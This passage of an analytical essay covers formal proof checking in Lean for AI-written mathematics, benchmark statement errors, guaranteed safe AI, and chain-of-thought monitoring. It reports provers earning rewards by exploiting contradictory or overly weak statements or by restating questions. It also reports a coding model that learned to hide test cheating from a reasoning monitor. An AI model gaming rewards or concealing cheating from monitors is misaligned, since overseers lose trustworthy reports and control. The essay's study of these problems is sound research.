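A computer can do most of the checking for the last three questions, though the second may need a large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, which applies the four questions to a website's own Lean files, also asks under the third question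 whether a proof uses only the standard axioms. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. Rechecking a proof with independent kernels helps answer the fourth question.

The first question is different because one side of the comparison is in ordinary language. A Lean expert could spot the error in Buzzard's version of Fermat's theorem by reading two lines, but other statements take much longer to read.

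### What OpenAI's Lean code proved

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with new results. About 290 came with Lean code, and Buzzard reports that in around 38 of these (about one in eight) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the Lean versions were complete.

One of the 38 papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement. But a reader told only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think Lean had checked the whole conjecture.

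Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that many of the papers had still not been checked against all four questions, though he had no reason to expect failures. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects to treating such results as settled. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but considers that belief basically an appeal to authority, and a certificate a poor substitute for mathematicians convincing themselves.

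*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) describes a similar gap in a much smaller project, a search for a faster way to multiply whole numbers. The project listed five of its ten parts as proved. Three of those proofs established the full claim, and the other two covered only special cases with fixed constants. An AI model working on one of the unsolved parts produced 21 theorems that passed the kernel but made no progress on the target.

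### A statement with 5,600 lines of definitions

A statement is harder to check when it uses concepts that Mathlib doesn't define. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), AI agents directed by its staff produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days, and the work exposed 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed changes.

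The file with the final statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines affect what the theorem means, because they contain the definitions. These include definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. Mathlib doesn't yet have most of these groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

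He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is a good argument against definitions that leave a simple group off the list, because they would make the claim that the list is complete false, and a sound checker would never accept a proof of it. It is a weaker argument against definitions that are too broad, because an extra entry on the list would not stop anyone from proving that every simple group appears there.

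### Errors in the benchmarks

Experts also make mistakes when they write short statements. For *ReForm* (2025), annotators compared the human-written Lean statements in two standard benchmarks with the original problems, and found errors in 16.4% of miniF2F and 38.5% of ProofNet. *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025) estimates the error rates at about 17% and 35%.

Many of the errors come from Lean's conventions. Lean gives every expression a value, so 2 − 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. One miniF2F problem supposes that

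(⁴√11)^(3x − 3) = 1/5

and asks for a proof that (⁴√11)^(6x + 2) is 121/25. The Lean version wrote the fourth root of 11 as 11^(1/4), but made 1/4 a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. The root therefore became 11⁰ = 1, and the assumption became 1 = 1/5. Anything follows from a false assumption. In the Lean community's discussion thread *ProverBench* (Rute, 2025), Thomas Zhu reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had "solved" the problem this way, while Kimina-Prover had not found the contradiction.

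The main subject of that thread was ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with the same prover. Alex Meiburg noticed that roughly a third of the problems used axioms, often incorrectly. One problem concerns a linear function T with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The file declared these facts as axioms about every linear function of that type, when they should have been assumptions about one particular T. Applied to the function that is zero everywhere, the first axiom gives 0 = 3. Eric Wieser derived "false" from the axioms in one line. Rute warned that DeepSeek's score on the benchmark might include problems its model had proved from such contradictions. He was surprised because the first DeepSeek-Prover had filtered its training data for contradictory assumptions.

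Other ProverBench statements were impossible to prove. In one, the translator forgot to define z in the conclusion, and Lean automatically treated it as an arbitrary number. That changed a claim about x^m + y^n into a false claim about every positive whole number. Niels Voss found errors in each of the first three problems he looked at.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks and found 398 defects that a program could certify, for example with a counterexample or a contradiction. ProverBench accounted for 208, of which 199 concerned axioms. These are counts of findings, and one problem can have several. The checks still certified eight defects in each of the two corrected versions of miniF2F presented in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025).

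Such errors can move a prover's score in either direction. After the audit corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, one prover solved three of them and another solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores, and the provers tested did worse on a corrected version of ProofNet than on the original. Research problems can be misstated in the same way. Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 because the Lean version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask, and people noticed the mistake only after seeing how trivial the proof was.

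*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) separately checked the proofs and statements in 635 proofs that the DeepSeek and Kimina teams had released for miniF2F. None contained a `sorry`. All 438 of DeepSeek's proofs passed the strictest test of axioms, as did 186 of Kimina's 197. The other 11 use `native_decide`, as GasStationManager had already found. But a neural network flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's test-set theorems as not matching the meaning of the original problems.

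That figure is close to the 16.4% that experts found for *ReForm*, but the similarity doesn't show that the network flagged the right problems. The audit also found that the files released as Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs contain only the problem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof.

### What a wrong statement teaches a prover

AlphaProof could train on mistranslated problems because most such errors do less harm in training than in a result that people rely on. If a translation drops half of a problem, a proof of the other half still consists of valid steps that the prover can learn from.

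Trivial statements can do more harm. If a hard theorem has contradictory assumptions, the only attempt to earn a reward may be one that finds the contradiction. Training then reinforces that attempt strongly, just as it would reinforce a proof that exploits a bug in Lean. Looking for contradictions is sometimes a legitimate way to prove a theorem, but on badly translated problems it lets the model earn the reward without doing the intended mathematics.

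Zhu suggested that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 may have learned to exploit translation errors in this way. The miniF2F problem is weak evidence of a learned habit, though, because simplifying the assumption with the standard tactic `norm_num` is enough to expose the contradiction, and a prover might do that as a routine step. Training one prover on clean statements and another on flawed ones would be a better test.

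A prover that must supply both an answer and a proof can exploit even a faithfully formalized problem. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, give the example of finding all real x such that x² = 4. The prover can answer "the set of all x such that x² = 4", and Lean accepts this because the resulting statement is true. They say this shortcut leads to reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Their own prover can propose only integers or decimals as new answers, so it can't repeat the question.

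They also use the search for flaws to test the statement itself. If a problem has one answer but a prover can prove two under the same Lean statement, the statement must be wrong. One problem asks how many children share 12 sweets if each gets four. The Lean version required only a number that divides 12, so both 3 and 6 passed. During training, a proof that works for one proposed answer earns a reward of 1, and a proof that works for two or more earns 2. This encourages the behaviour that Zhu worried about, but here the developers use it to identify statements to throw out. The test flagged 1.8% of problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol and at least 6.1% of those translated by smaller open models.

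A prover that can edit the whole file can also change the theorem. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, altered 50 theorems, mostly making them false, and asked a language model to prove them without changing them. In 100 runs with the standard prompt, the model usually returned the file untouched, but once it put back an assumption the researchers had removed. This edit repaired the theorem, but a prover with the same freedom could replace a hard theorem with an easy one. The team's tool rejected the edit because it compares each statement with a stored version.

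### How accurate are checks of the statement?

Expert review is the usual standard, but the error rates in miniF2F and ProofNet show how much even careful people miss. To help reviewers, a program can use Lean to search for a counterexample, try to prove the theorem's negation, or check whether the assumptions contradict each other. It can also remove each assumption in turn. If the proof still works, the removed assumption may have been included by mistake.

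If a problem already has a trusted Lean version, a program can try to prove that a new translation is equivalent to it, as the AlphaProof team did. A successful proof shows that the new translation is correct, provided that the trusted version is, but most new problems have no trusted version. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) uses equivalence proofs where possible and relies on language models and human reviewers for the rest.

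Another method is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language. For *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), a model that saw only the Lean code described its meaning so that a judge could compare the description with the textbook. The translator must not see the original, or it may repeat the intended meaning instead of describing the code. In one of the study's collections, however, the only ordinary-language description available for 1,834 of the 1,864 entries was one that the AI system had written alongside its own Lean code, so comparing the two mostly tested whether the system's outputs were consistent with each other.

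The general method that needs the fewest resources is to have a language model compare the original with the Lean statement directly. The table compares its results with those of Lean's own checks. The last row comes from the audit of benchmarks, and the others come from Che and colleagues.

| Check | Statements tested | Wrong statements or errors found | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
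| Lean finds a counterexample or contradiction | 1,527 | about 5% | 96% |
| The same, plus unneeded assumptions | 1,527 | 8% | 88% |
| Language model (Qwen3.5-122B) | 1,487 | 87% | 87% |
| The same model, graduate-level statements only | 143 | – | 51% |
| GPT-5.2, asked about six kinds of error | 92 | 91% | 24% |

When Lean's checks flag a statement, the flag is reliable, but they miss nearly all wrong statements, because most of these are true and consistent but don't say what was meant. The two apparent false alarms in the first row were probably correct, since both statements are false when n = 0, although human annotators had labeled them faithful.

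The language models find far more errors, but they also raise many more false alarms on difficult material. The last row is a particularly hard test because its problems were chosen for their known errors, and GPT-5.2 had six chances to raise a false alarm on each one. The best of seven models correctly judged 85.8% of the 859 labelled statements in *ReForm*'s set, though newer models may do better.

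*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) reports an expert review of 138 translations that two language models had both accepted as faithful. The expert agreed in 97.8% of cases, which shows that translations accepted by both models were usually faithful, although the expert could see the models' scores. The review included no translations that the models had rejected, so it doesn't show how many of those were faithful.

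Machine translations may already be about as accurate as the benchmarks' human-written statements. Reviewers judged *ReForm*'s translations correct for 86.1% of miniF2F problems and 69.4% of ProofNet problems. They judged 83.6% and 61.5% of the human-written statements correct, although these didn't cover exactly the same problems.

### One inexact judgement per theorem

Exact process supervision therefore still depends on an inexact judgement, often made by a learned model, about whether the formal statement says what was meant. A process reward model judges every step, so its small errors compound over a long proof. The statement needs to be judged only once per theorem, so the chance of misjudging it does not grow with the number of tactics in the proof.

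Errors in judging whether a formal statement says what was meant are also harder for a prover to exploit than errors in a process reward model (PRM), where policies learn to write bad steps that score well. Developers usually fix the statements before training, so the prover can't learn to write wrong ones that the judge accepts. A model that translates informal statements into formal ones could learn to write them if it were trained to satisfy the judge.

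But the judge's mistakes can still be more common among the theorems a prover solves than in the original set. Suppose 10 of 100 hard problems are misstated in a way that makes them trivial, and the prover solves those 10 plus 20 of the other 90. A third of its solved theorems are then misstatements, compared with a tenth of the original set. False statements drop out because they can't be proved, but statements that are too easy are the most likely to remain. Statements are therefore worth rechecking after a prover has solved them, especially when a famous problem turns out to have a short proof.

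A correct judgement can also go out of date, because a theorem's meaning depends on definitions elsewhere in the code. Che and colleagues examined 229 pairs of successive versions of Mathlib files and treated every theorem in the earlier version as approved by a person. Of the 12,898 approvals, 118 needed another look because the statement or a definition behind it had changed in a way that failed the kernel's equivalence check. In 78 of those cases, the text of the theorem itself was unchanged.

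## What does checkable reasoning cost, and where is it impossible?

If checkable reasoning carried an alignment tax, a system would fail to solve some problems in Lean that it can solve in ordinary language, or would need more time and computation to solve them. The 2025 contest results suggest that working in Lean did take extra time. By late 2026 the leading companies had largely avoided this extra time during the search for a proof, because their models often find the proof in prose and write the Lean version afterwards. Outside mathematics and software, there is often nothing precise for a checker to check against.

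### The same contests in prose and in Lean

In 2024 the formal approach was ahead. AlphaProof achieved a silver-level score on Olympiad problems that Google DeepMind also used to test a Gemini-based system that reasoned in prose. The company wrote that the prose system's results "showed great promise" but gave no score. It argued for Lean partly on grounds of capability, because prose systems produced plausible but false steps even though they could learn from far more data.

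A year later, models that wrote proofs in ordinary language had caught up with formal systems. At the 2025 IMO, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points within the students' time limit, using only ordinary language. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models. ByteDance's Seed-Prover also solved five of the six problems, mostly in Lean, but it took days and finished one of the five after the contest.

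| Contest | System | Language | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal | 28 of 42 points | Up to three days per problem |
| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | Prose | 35 of 42 points | Two sessions of 4.5 hours |
| IMO 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Prose | Five of six problems | – |
| IMO 2025 | Seed-Prover | Mostly Lean | Five of six problems | Several days |
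| Putnam 2024 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | Prose | 118 of 120 points | – |
| Putnam 2025 | Axiom's prover | Lean | Twelve of twelve problems | Eight within the exam time |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of Lean. AlphaProof's network has only 3 billion parameters and is a year older than the Gemini model, which is almost certainly much larger. People translated AlphaProof's problems into Lean by hand, a step that prose systems don't need. Human markers can also give partial credit for an incomplete argument, which Lean doesn't. The two Putnam results come from different years' exams.

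A fair test would give one model the same problems and the same amount of computing twice, once in prose and once in Lean. The contests include no such test. The best evidence that working in Lean takes more computing is the time difference in 2025, but it is rough because elapsed time also depends on how many chips a company uses.

Whatever the tax was, it has shrunk. General-purpose models now get perfect scores on ProofBench for about a dollar per problem.

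### Finding the proof first and formalising it afterwards

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased model Astra had solved ten open problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcement in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean proof of each result only after that.

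A proof can be checked in Lean within a day of being found, but mathematicians may need much longer to understand why the theorem is true. On 18 October an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and the Lean version was ready the next day. The company published both on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes recruiting outside experts to organise groups that would work through them.

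Not every result gets a Lean proof so quickly. OpenAI released its hundreds of papers on 6 October and promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. It estimated that an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. That figure may leave out failed attempts, and the model failed on about nine in ten of the 4,000 problems it was given.

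Errors in that release give some indication of how useful the missing Lean proofs might be. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and according to the Xena Project, none of them had Lean code. This is limited evidence, since one mistake seems to account for all three withdrawals and most of the papers in the release had no Lean code anyway. Leech and colleagues count another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

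Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude developed many of its recent results in Lean and in prose at the same time, rather than in prose first. Claude seems to test its ideas with partial Lean proofs, much as it does with numerical simulations. Used this way, exact checking may increase capability rather than reduce it, though Anthropic offers this as an impression and gives no measurements.

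### Thirteen million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work it can take to formalise a long argument. Andrew Wiles published the original proof in 1995, after a year spent repairing a gap that a reviewer had found. His 129-page paper relies on a large body of earlier work, most of which nobody had yet formalised in Lean.

Claude followed a simplified account of Wiles's argument, written by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor in 1995, so it didn't have to discover a proof. Kevin Buzzard, who had led a project to formalise the theorem since 2024, points out in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that his team had been working on a more modern proof.

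The first attempts failed because the Claude agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of theorem statements and their dependencies. Dozens of agents used the map to choose what to prove next. Prove2Me also stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation, and describes each statement in ordinary language so that agents can find results to reuse.

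The successful run took 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives the details:

| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Main theorems in the final proof | 29,511 |
| Supporting lemmas | About 533,000 |
| Lines of Lean | About 13 million, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion |

That works out at about 200,000 tokens and 440 lines per theorem. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average result in OpenAI's October release took between 1 and 20 million tokens, so formalising Fermat took between 300 and 6,000 times as many. This comparison overstates how many tokens formalisation usually takes, because this was the largest Lean proof anyone had written at the time and much of it built up background that a newer theorem might be able to reuse.

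People wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. They sometimes commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. The finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator confirmed that its statement matches Mathlib's, and the independent kernel nanoda also accepted it.

Ordinary-language reasoning was still essential to the run. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. Lean couldn't have done this, because rejecting a bad proof of a false statement doesn't show that no good proof exists. On the third day, one agent was relying on a false claim about the coefficients of certain functions until another agent noticed the error. The first agent confirmed it by working through an example in prose, then dropped its planned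 route.

The checked proof still takes a very large machine just to compile. Mathlib wouldn't accept it in its current form, so turning it into shared library code would take more work, although Buzzard thinks AI-written formalisations are now robust enough for others to build on. De Moura writes that people in the Lean community are already proposing libraries of more than a billion lines.

The time needed to write such proofs is falling quickly. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), Anthropic researchers announced on 9 November that they could now do in 30 hours what had taken 11 days. In a smaller project, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

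### What it means if the checker comes last

When a model works in prose and formalises at the end, Lean doesn't restrict its search. The model can use analogies, guesses and half-finished arguments that no tactic could express. Checking is a separate use of computation, which a developer can limit to the results that matter. With this approach, the alignment tax on capability is close to zero.

But the arrangement also gives up the step-by-step training feedback that process supervision was meant to provide. Lean certifies the theorem, but the model that found the proof need not have been trained on Lean's verdicts. It could have learned to reason from outcome rewards, a learned judge or human writing, and the certificate would look the same. These successes are therefore poor evidence that exact step feedback makes a model better at mathematics.

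They aren't evidence against it either, because the announcements don't describe the rewards used in training. A general-purpose model may have trained on Lean problems, among other things. In OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the researcher James R. Lee describes a model being trained mainly to think more rigorously, so that it could work for many hours and stay confident in its conclusions. It solved two research problems early on and, by the team's estimate, at least three more as training continued. He doesn't explain what the training rewarded.

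A certificate produced afterwards shows only that the Lean proof is valid. It doesn't check the model's private reasoning or the published manuscript, which can take a different route from the Lean proof. If the model worked around a gap in the manuscript while formalising it, the theorem would still be proved, but the gap could remain in the paper.

### Translating each prose step into Lean

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tries to bring exact checking closer to reasoning written in prose. A model translates the individual steps of a solution into small Lean theorems, each stating that the step follows from what came before, and a prover then tries to prove them.

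In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the solution concludes that the original price was $36. In the Lean version, the hypotheses are that the sale price is 14.40 and that it equals 0.4 times the original price, and the theorem to prove is that the original price is 36. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 gets up to 16 attempts at each theorem.

The translator has already done the step a student might get wrong, recognizing that 60% off leaves 40% to pay. If the solution had used 0.6 and answered $24, and the translator had copied the mistake, Lean would have accepted the step because 0.6 × 24 is 14.40. Lean checks the arithmetic exactly, but it relies on the translator for an equation that matches the problem.

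Liu and colleagues took 43,652 steps from a model's solutions to 500 competition problems. Their system turned 30,809 of them, about 71%, into Lean statements that compiled. The other steps were too hard to translate or needed no check, as when a sentence only repeated the question. The prover found proofs for 81% of the translated steps, or about 57% of all steps.

A failed Lean proof doesn't show that a step is wrong, since the translation may be bad or the prover too weak. The system therefore gives each step one of four labels (no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved), and a very small neural network turns the sequence of labels into a score for the solution. The system then combines this score with one from an ordinary PRM.

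The team tested the method by choosing the best of five solutions to each problem in MATH-500, the same 500 problems OpenAI held out in 2023.

| Method of choosing | Solutions by Llama 3.1 | Solutions by GPT-4o | Solutions by DeepSeekMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5% | 78.9% | 39.3% |
| Lean labels only | 55.1% | 78.9% | 48.2% |
| Best single PRM | 58.1% | 79.8% | 49.7% |
| Best pair of learned reward models | 59.6% | 79.8% | 50.1% |
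| Lean labels and a PRM (Safe) | 60.0% | 80.4% | 52.4% |

Lean's labels alone did worse than the best PRM in every column. Adding them to a PRM helped, but for Llama 3.1, combining two learned models gave most of the same gain. The clearest benefit was 2.3 points for DeepSeekMath. The method needs about four to eight times as many model queries as a PRM, which Liu and colleagues think could make it hard to use in reinforcement learning.

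These models were small by current standards, and a 2026 system would surely translate and prove a larger share of the steps, but it would still need a model to interpret each sentence.

### Training a PRM on exact labels

Another way to combine the two is to label the data with formal tools and have a learned model do the judging. An early version, *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024), used Lean's compiler to find the first error in each attempted translation and trained a verifier on those labels. FoVer, the method Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, was meant to produce a PRM that could judge ordinary prose.

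Kamoi and colleagues had small models write solutions in formal notation, then labelled the steps with Isabelle and with Z3, a program that solves logical problems automatically. Suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and A. A first step that concludes B from A and "A implies B" is sound. If the next step concludes C from B and "A implies B", it is wrong because it cites the wrong premise. Z3 shows this by finding a case in which B is true and C is false. They collected 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong, without human labelling.

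PRMs trained on this formal material got better at judging reasoning written in prose. On ProcessBench, the share of cases in which a PRM scored a correct step above a wrong one rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a model based on Llama 3.1, and from 75.9% to 85.8% for one based on Qwen 2.5. When the PRMs chose the best of seven solutions, average accuracy in logic and mathematics improved by only 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points.

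Some of what the models learned from exact labels also carried over to prose tasks that look nothing like formal proofs, but the gains were uneven. The Llama-based PRM became better at choosing solutions to puzzles about schedules, shuffled objects and sorted words, where average accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.0%. The Qwen-based PRM gained only one point on the same puzzles, and the Llama-based PRM lost two points on a broad test of knowledge outside mathematics.

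As a side effect, training made the model stricter. One solution harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44 in the middle of a calculation. The untrained model scored that step 1.00, and the trained model scored it 0.68.

FoVer trains its PRM on exact labels, but the PRM can still make mistakes, which a policy could learn to exploit. Kamoi and colleagues tested it only as a judge of finished solutions, so their results don't show how well it would work as a reward during training.

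### Software needs a specification

Programs are the most natural place to use proof checkers outside mathematics, because a program is already a formal object with exact rules for what it does. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* explains that automatic solvers run a billion times a day in the security controls of Amazon's cloud storage. These solvers are fast and predictable enough to do this because they accept only questions in a simple logical language. General proof assistants such as Lean can express far more but have been much harder to use. AI is making them easier to use, as agents showed when they verified Signal's cryptography.

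A program doesn't come with an independent statement of what it should do, so someone has to write one, and it is easy to leave something out. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. These two conditions are enough for sorting, but a hospital's scheduling system might need hundreds, some of which would depend on what the staff find acceptable.

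This is the same problem as checking that a Lean theorem matches the original statement, except that there may be no original. A mathematician can compare a formalized conjecture with its statement in a book, but the buyers of a program often have only a rough idea of what they want until they see the program fail.

Some properties of a step are easy to specify even when its purpose isn't. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives an AI agent feedback on each step by checking the operation against its declared types, the kinds of data it must take in and return. If an operation should return a list of dates, a program can check this without a trained judge, but the dates could still be wrong. The paper notes that an agent's individual actions usually aren't clearly right or wrong, so process reward models (PRMs) for agents have to estimate correctness from eventual outcomes.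 Process supervision was meant to avoid this dependence on outcomes.

Most tasks people give AI have no formal definition of a correct step. No rules of inference determine whether a doctor should order another test, whether a paragraph is fair to the person it describes, or whether a negotiator should wait a day. A developer could invent rules for these tasks, and a program could apply them exactly, but the policy would learn to satisfy those rules even where they reward the wrong step.

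### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for extending formal checking to the wider world is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argued that testing can't establish that a powerful AI system is safe, because a test covers only the situations someone thought to try. Where a failure could be catastrophic, they wanted the kind of assurance that engineers demand of aircraft and nuclear plants.

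Their framework has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof can show that the probability of harm is below some limit, rather than that harm is impossible. A developer could also require a proof for each action an AI proposes and block any action that lacks one. That would be exact process supervision of behaviour, with the world model replacing Lean's axioms and the specification replacing the theorem.

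Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols describe that world correctly. To prove that its DNA synthesis machine can never make a dangerous virus, a company would need a formal account of what any given sequence does inside a human body, and biology has nothing close to one. Even if the relevant scientific laws were known perfectly, a proof about a physical device would also need accurate facts about that device, which can wear out or be tampered with after the inspection. Such a proof is therefore worth little without someone to inspect the device, whereas a stranger can check a mathematical proof from its text alone.

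The size of the problem is easy to see with some arithmetic. Let ε be the limit that the proof sets on the probability of harm according to the model, and δ the probability that the model leaves out something that matters. Then

true risk ≤ ε + δ

A proof may bring ε, the bound on the chance of failure within the formal model, down to one in a million. But if there is a one-in-twenty chance (δ) that the model is missing something important, the bound on the chance of failure in the real world is still about 5%. Better provers reduce ε, or the work of establishing it, but don't affect δ.

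The 2024 paper already contains supporters' partial answer, which is that a world model doesn't have to be accurate in every detail if it is cautious. For example, an engineer who doesn't know how strong a beam is can assume the lowest plausible strength, and the proof then holds for any stronger beam. This works well when the uncertainty is about a number, but less well when nobody has thought of the danger, because no cautious value exists for a factor that isn't in the model. A model that allows for every possibility may also approve almost no actions.

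Writing proofs used to be so laborious that verifying anything large seemed impractical, but events since 2024, particularly the Fermat run, suggest that this obstacle to the proposal is disappearing. The run doesn't answer Dickson's main objection, because its agents had an exact statement to prove and a published argument to follow, and nobody has an equivalent statement for "do no harm". AI could also help write world models and specifications, but people would still have to judge whether those are right, and they would have to check a world model against the world instead of against a sentence in a textbook.

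De Moura treats specifications as the growing part of the work. His interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, covers what he calls requirement gaps and model gaps, which correspond to the two weak points in the framework. It also covers a more modest target for proof, the sandboxes and security policies that limit what an AI agent can do. A sandbox is software, so a statement such as "no program in here can write to files outside this folder" has an exact meaning, and most of what could break it is also software. Proving it wouldn't require a theory of biology or human values, but it wouldn't show whether the agent's work inside the folder is any good.

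## Does training against a proof checker make the model itself safer?

A proof that Lean accepts is strong evidence about the theorem but hardly any about the model that wrote it. The kernel would accept the same proof object from an honest prover, from one that cheats whenever it can, or from a program that typed it at random. People can therefore rely on the proof without trusting whatever wrote it, but no kernel checks the same model's work when it later summarises test results for a user or runs commands on a company's server.

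Exact checking can therefore make a model safer to use without making it more trustworthy. OpenAI's 2023 case for process supervision was about the model itself. OpenAI argued that process supervision rewards an approved process, encourages readable reasoning and, in effect, reduces reward hacking. These three arguments apply differently when Lean replaces the human labellers.

### Lean checks the proof but not the plan

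In OpenAI's experiment, the labellers judged the model's written reasoning. Many provers write a long plan in ordinary language before the Lean code, but Lean checks only the code. When DeepSeek-Prover-V2 plans first, the code is probably only about a ninth of what it writes.

Training still changes the plan, because when Lean accepts a proof, the algorithm makes every token of that attempt more probable. A whole-proof reward like the one in *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) therefore favours whatever text tends to come before a valid proof, even if that text contains false claims. Kim and Yun's rewards for single tactics wouldn't correct a bad plan either, since they too depend only on the Lean code.

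OpenAI's first argument therefore holds for the Lean code but not for the plan, which is the closest thing to the model's thinking that a person can read.

One reply is that developers should leave the plan alone anyway. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment in which a reasoning model learning to write code sometimes cheated on its tests. A second model read its reasoning and caught most of the cheating, because the first model often wrote down what it was about to do. The researchers then based part of the first model's reward on the second model's verdict, so writing about cheating lowered its reward. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often but its reasoning no longer mentioned it. The team advised developers not to put strong pressure on visible reasoning, and used the term "monitorability tax" for whatever developers give up by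 following that advice.

This is in tension with OpenAI's argument two years earlier, which counted training a model to write reasoning "endorsed by humans" as a benefit. The two cases differ, though, because OpenAI's process reward model judged whether each step was correct mathematics. A model can cheat just as well without stating its intentions, but leaving out a necessary step breaks the solution. Rewarding correct steps should therefore encourage less concealment than punishing stated intentions does. Policies can still learn to write steps that only look right, as those trained against process reward models did.

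Lean-based training doesn't directly reward or penalize the wording of the plan. If a prover found a bug in its checker, the plan might mention it, and the reward would not have trained the model to leave that out. This helps only when the model writes a plan, and DeepSeek's small prover produced its false Putnam proofs in the mode that skips the plan.

The value of reading a model's reasoning may also be falling. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in this kind of monitoring as one imperfect safeguard among several, but warned that it might be fragile. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *Interpretability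 team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

For theorem proving, combining a checked proof with an unsupervised plan still seems sensible. A mistake in the plan can't get into the theorem, and a plan that no one has trained to look good is better evidence of what the model is doing. Most other tasks don't end in a proof, so leaving the reasoning unsupervised means the work gets no exact check.

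### Can people follow a machine-written proof?

OpenAI's second argument depends on the judge being a person. Human labellers tend to approve steps they can follow, so a model trained on their approval should learn to write such steps. But Lean's kernel accepts a valid proof whether or not people can follow it, so a single call to `nlinarith` passes just as a page of carefully explained lemmas does.

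Each step of a Lean proof has a precise meaning, and a reader can place the cursor anywhere in the file to see the goals at that point. Someone who doubts a lemma in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can look up exactly what it states and which results it uses. But the proof is 13 million lines long, so reading all of it at one line per second would take about 150 days nonstop.

In the best-known experiment on readable solutions, from 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to solve grade-school mathematics problems in ordinary language. They found that rewarding models only for correct answers could make the solutions harder for people to check. They then trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, together with "helpful" and "sneaky" provers. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and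 the sneaky prover for wrong ones that it accepted.

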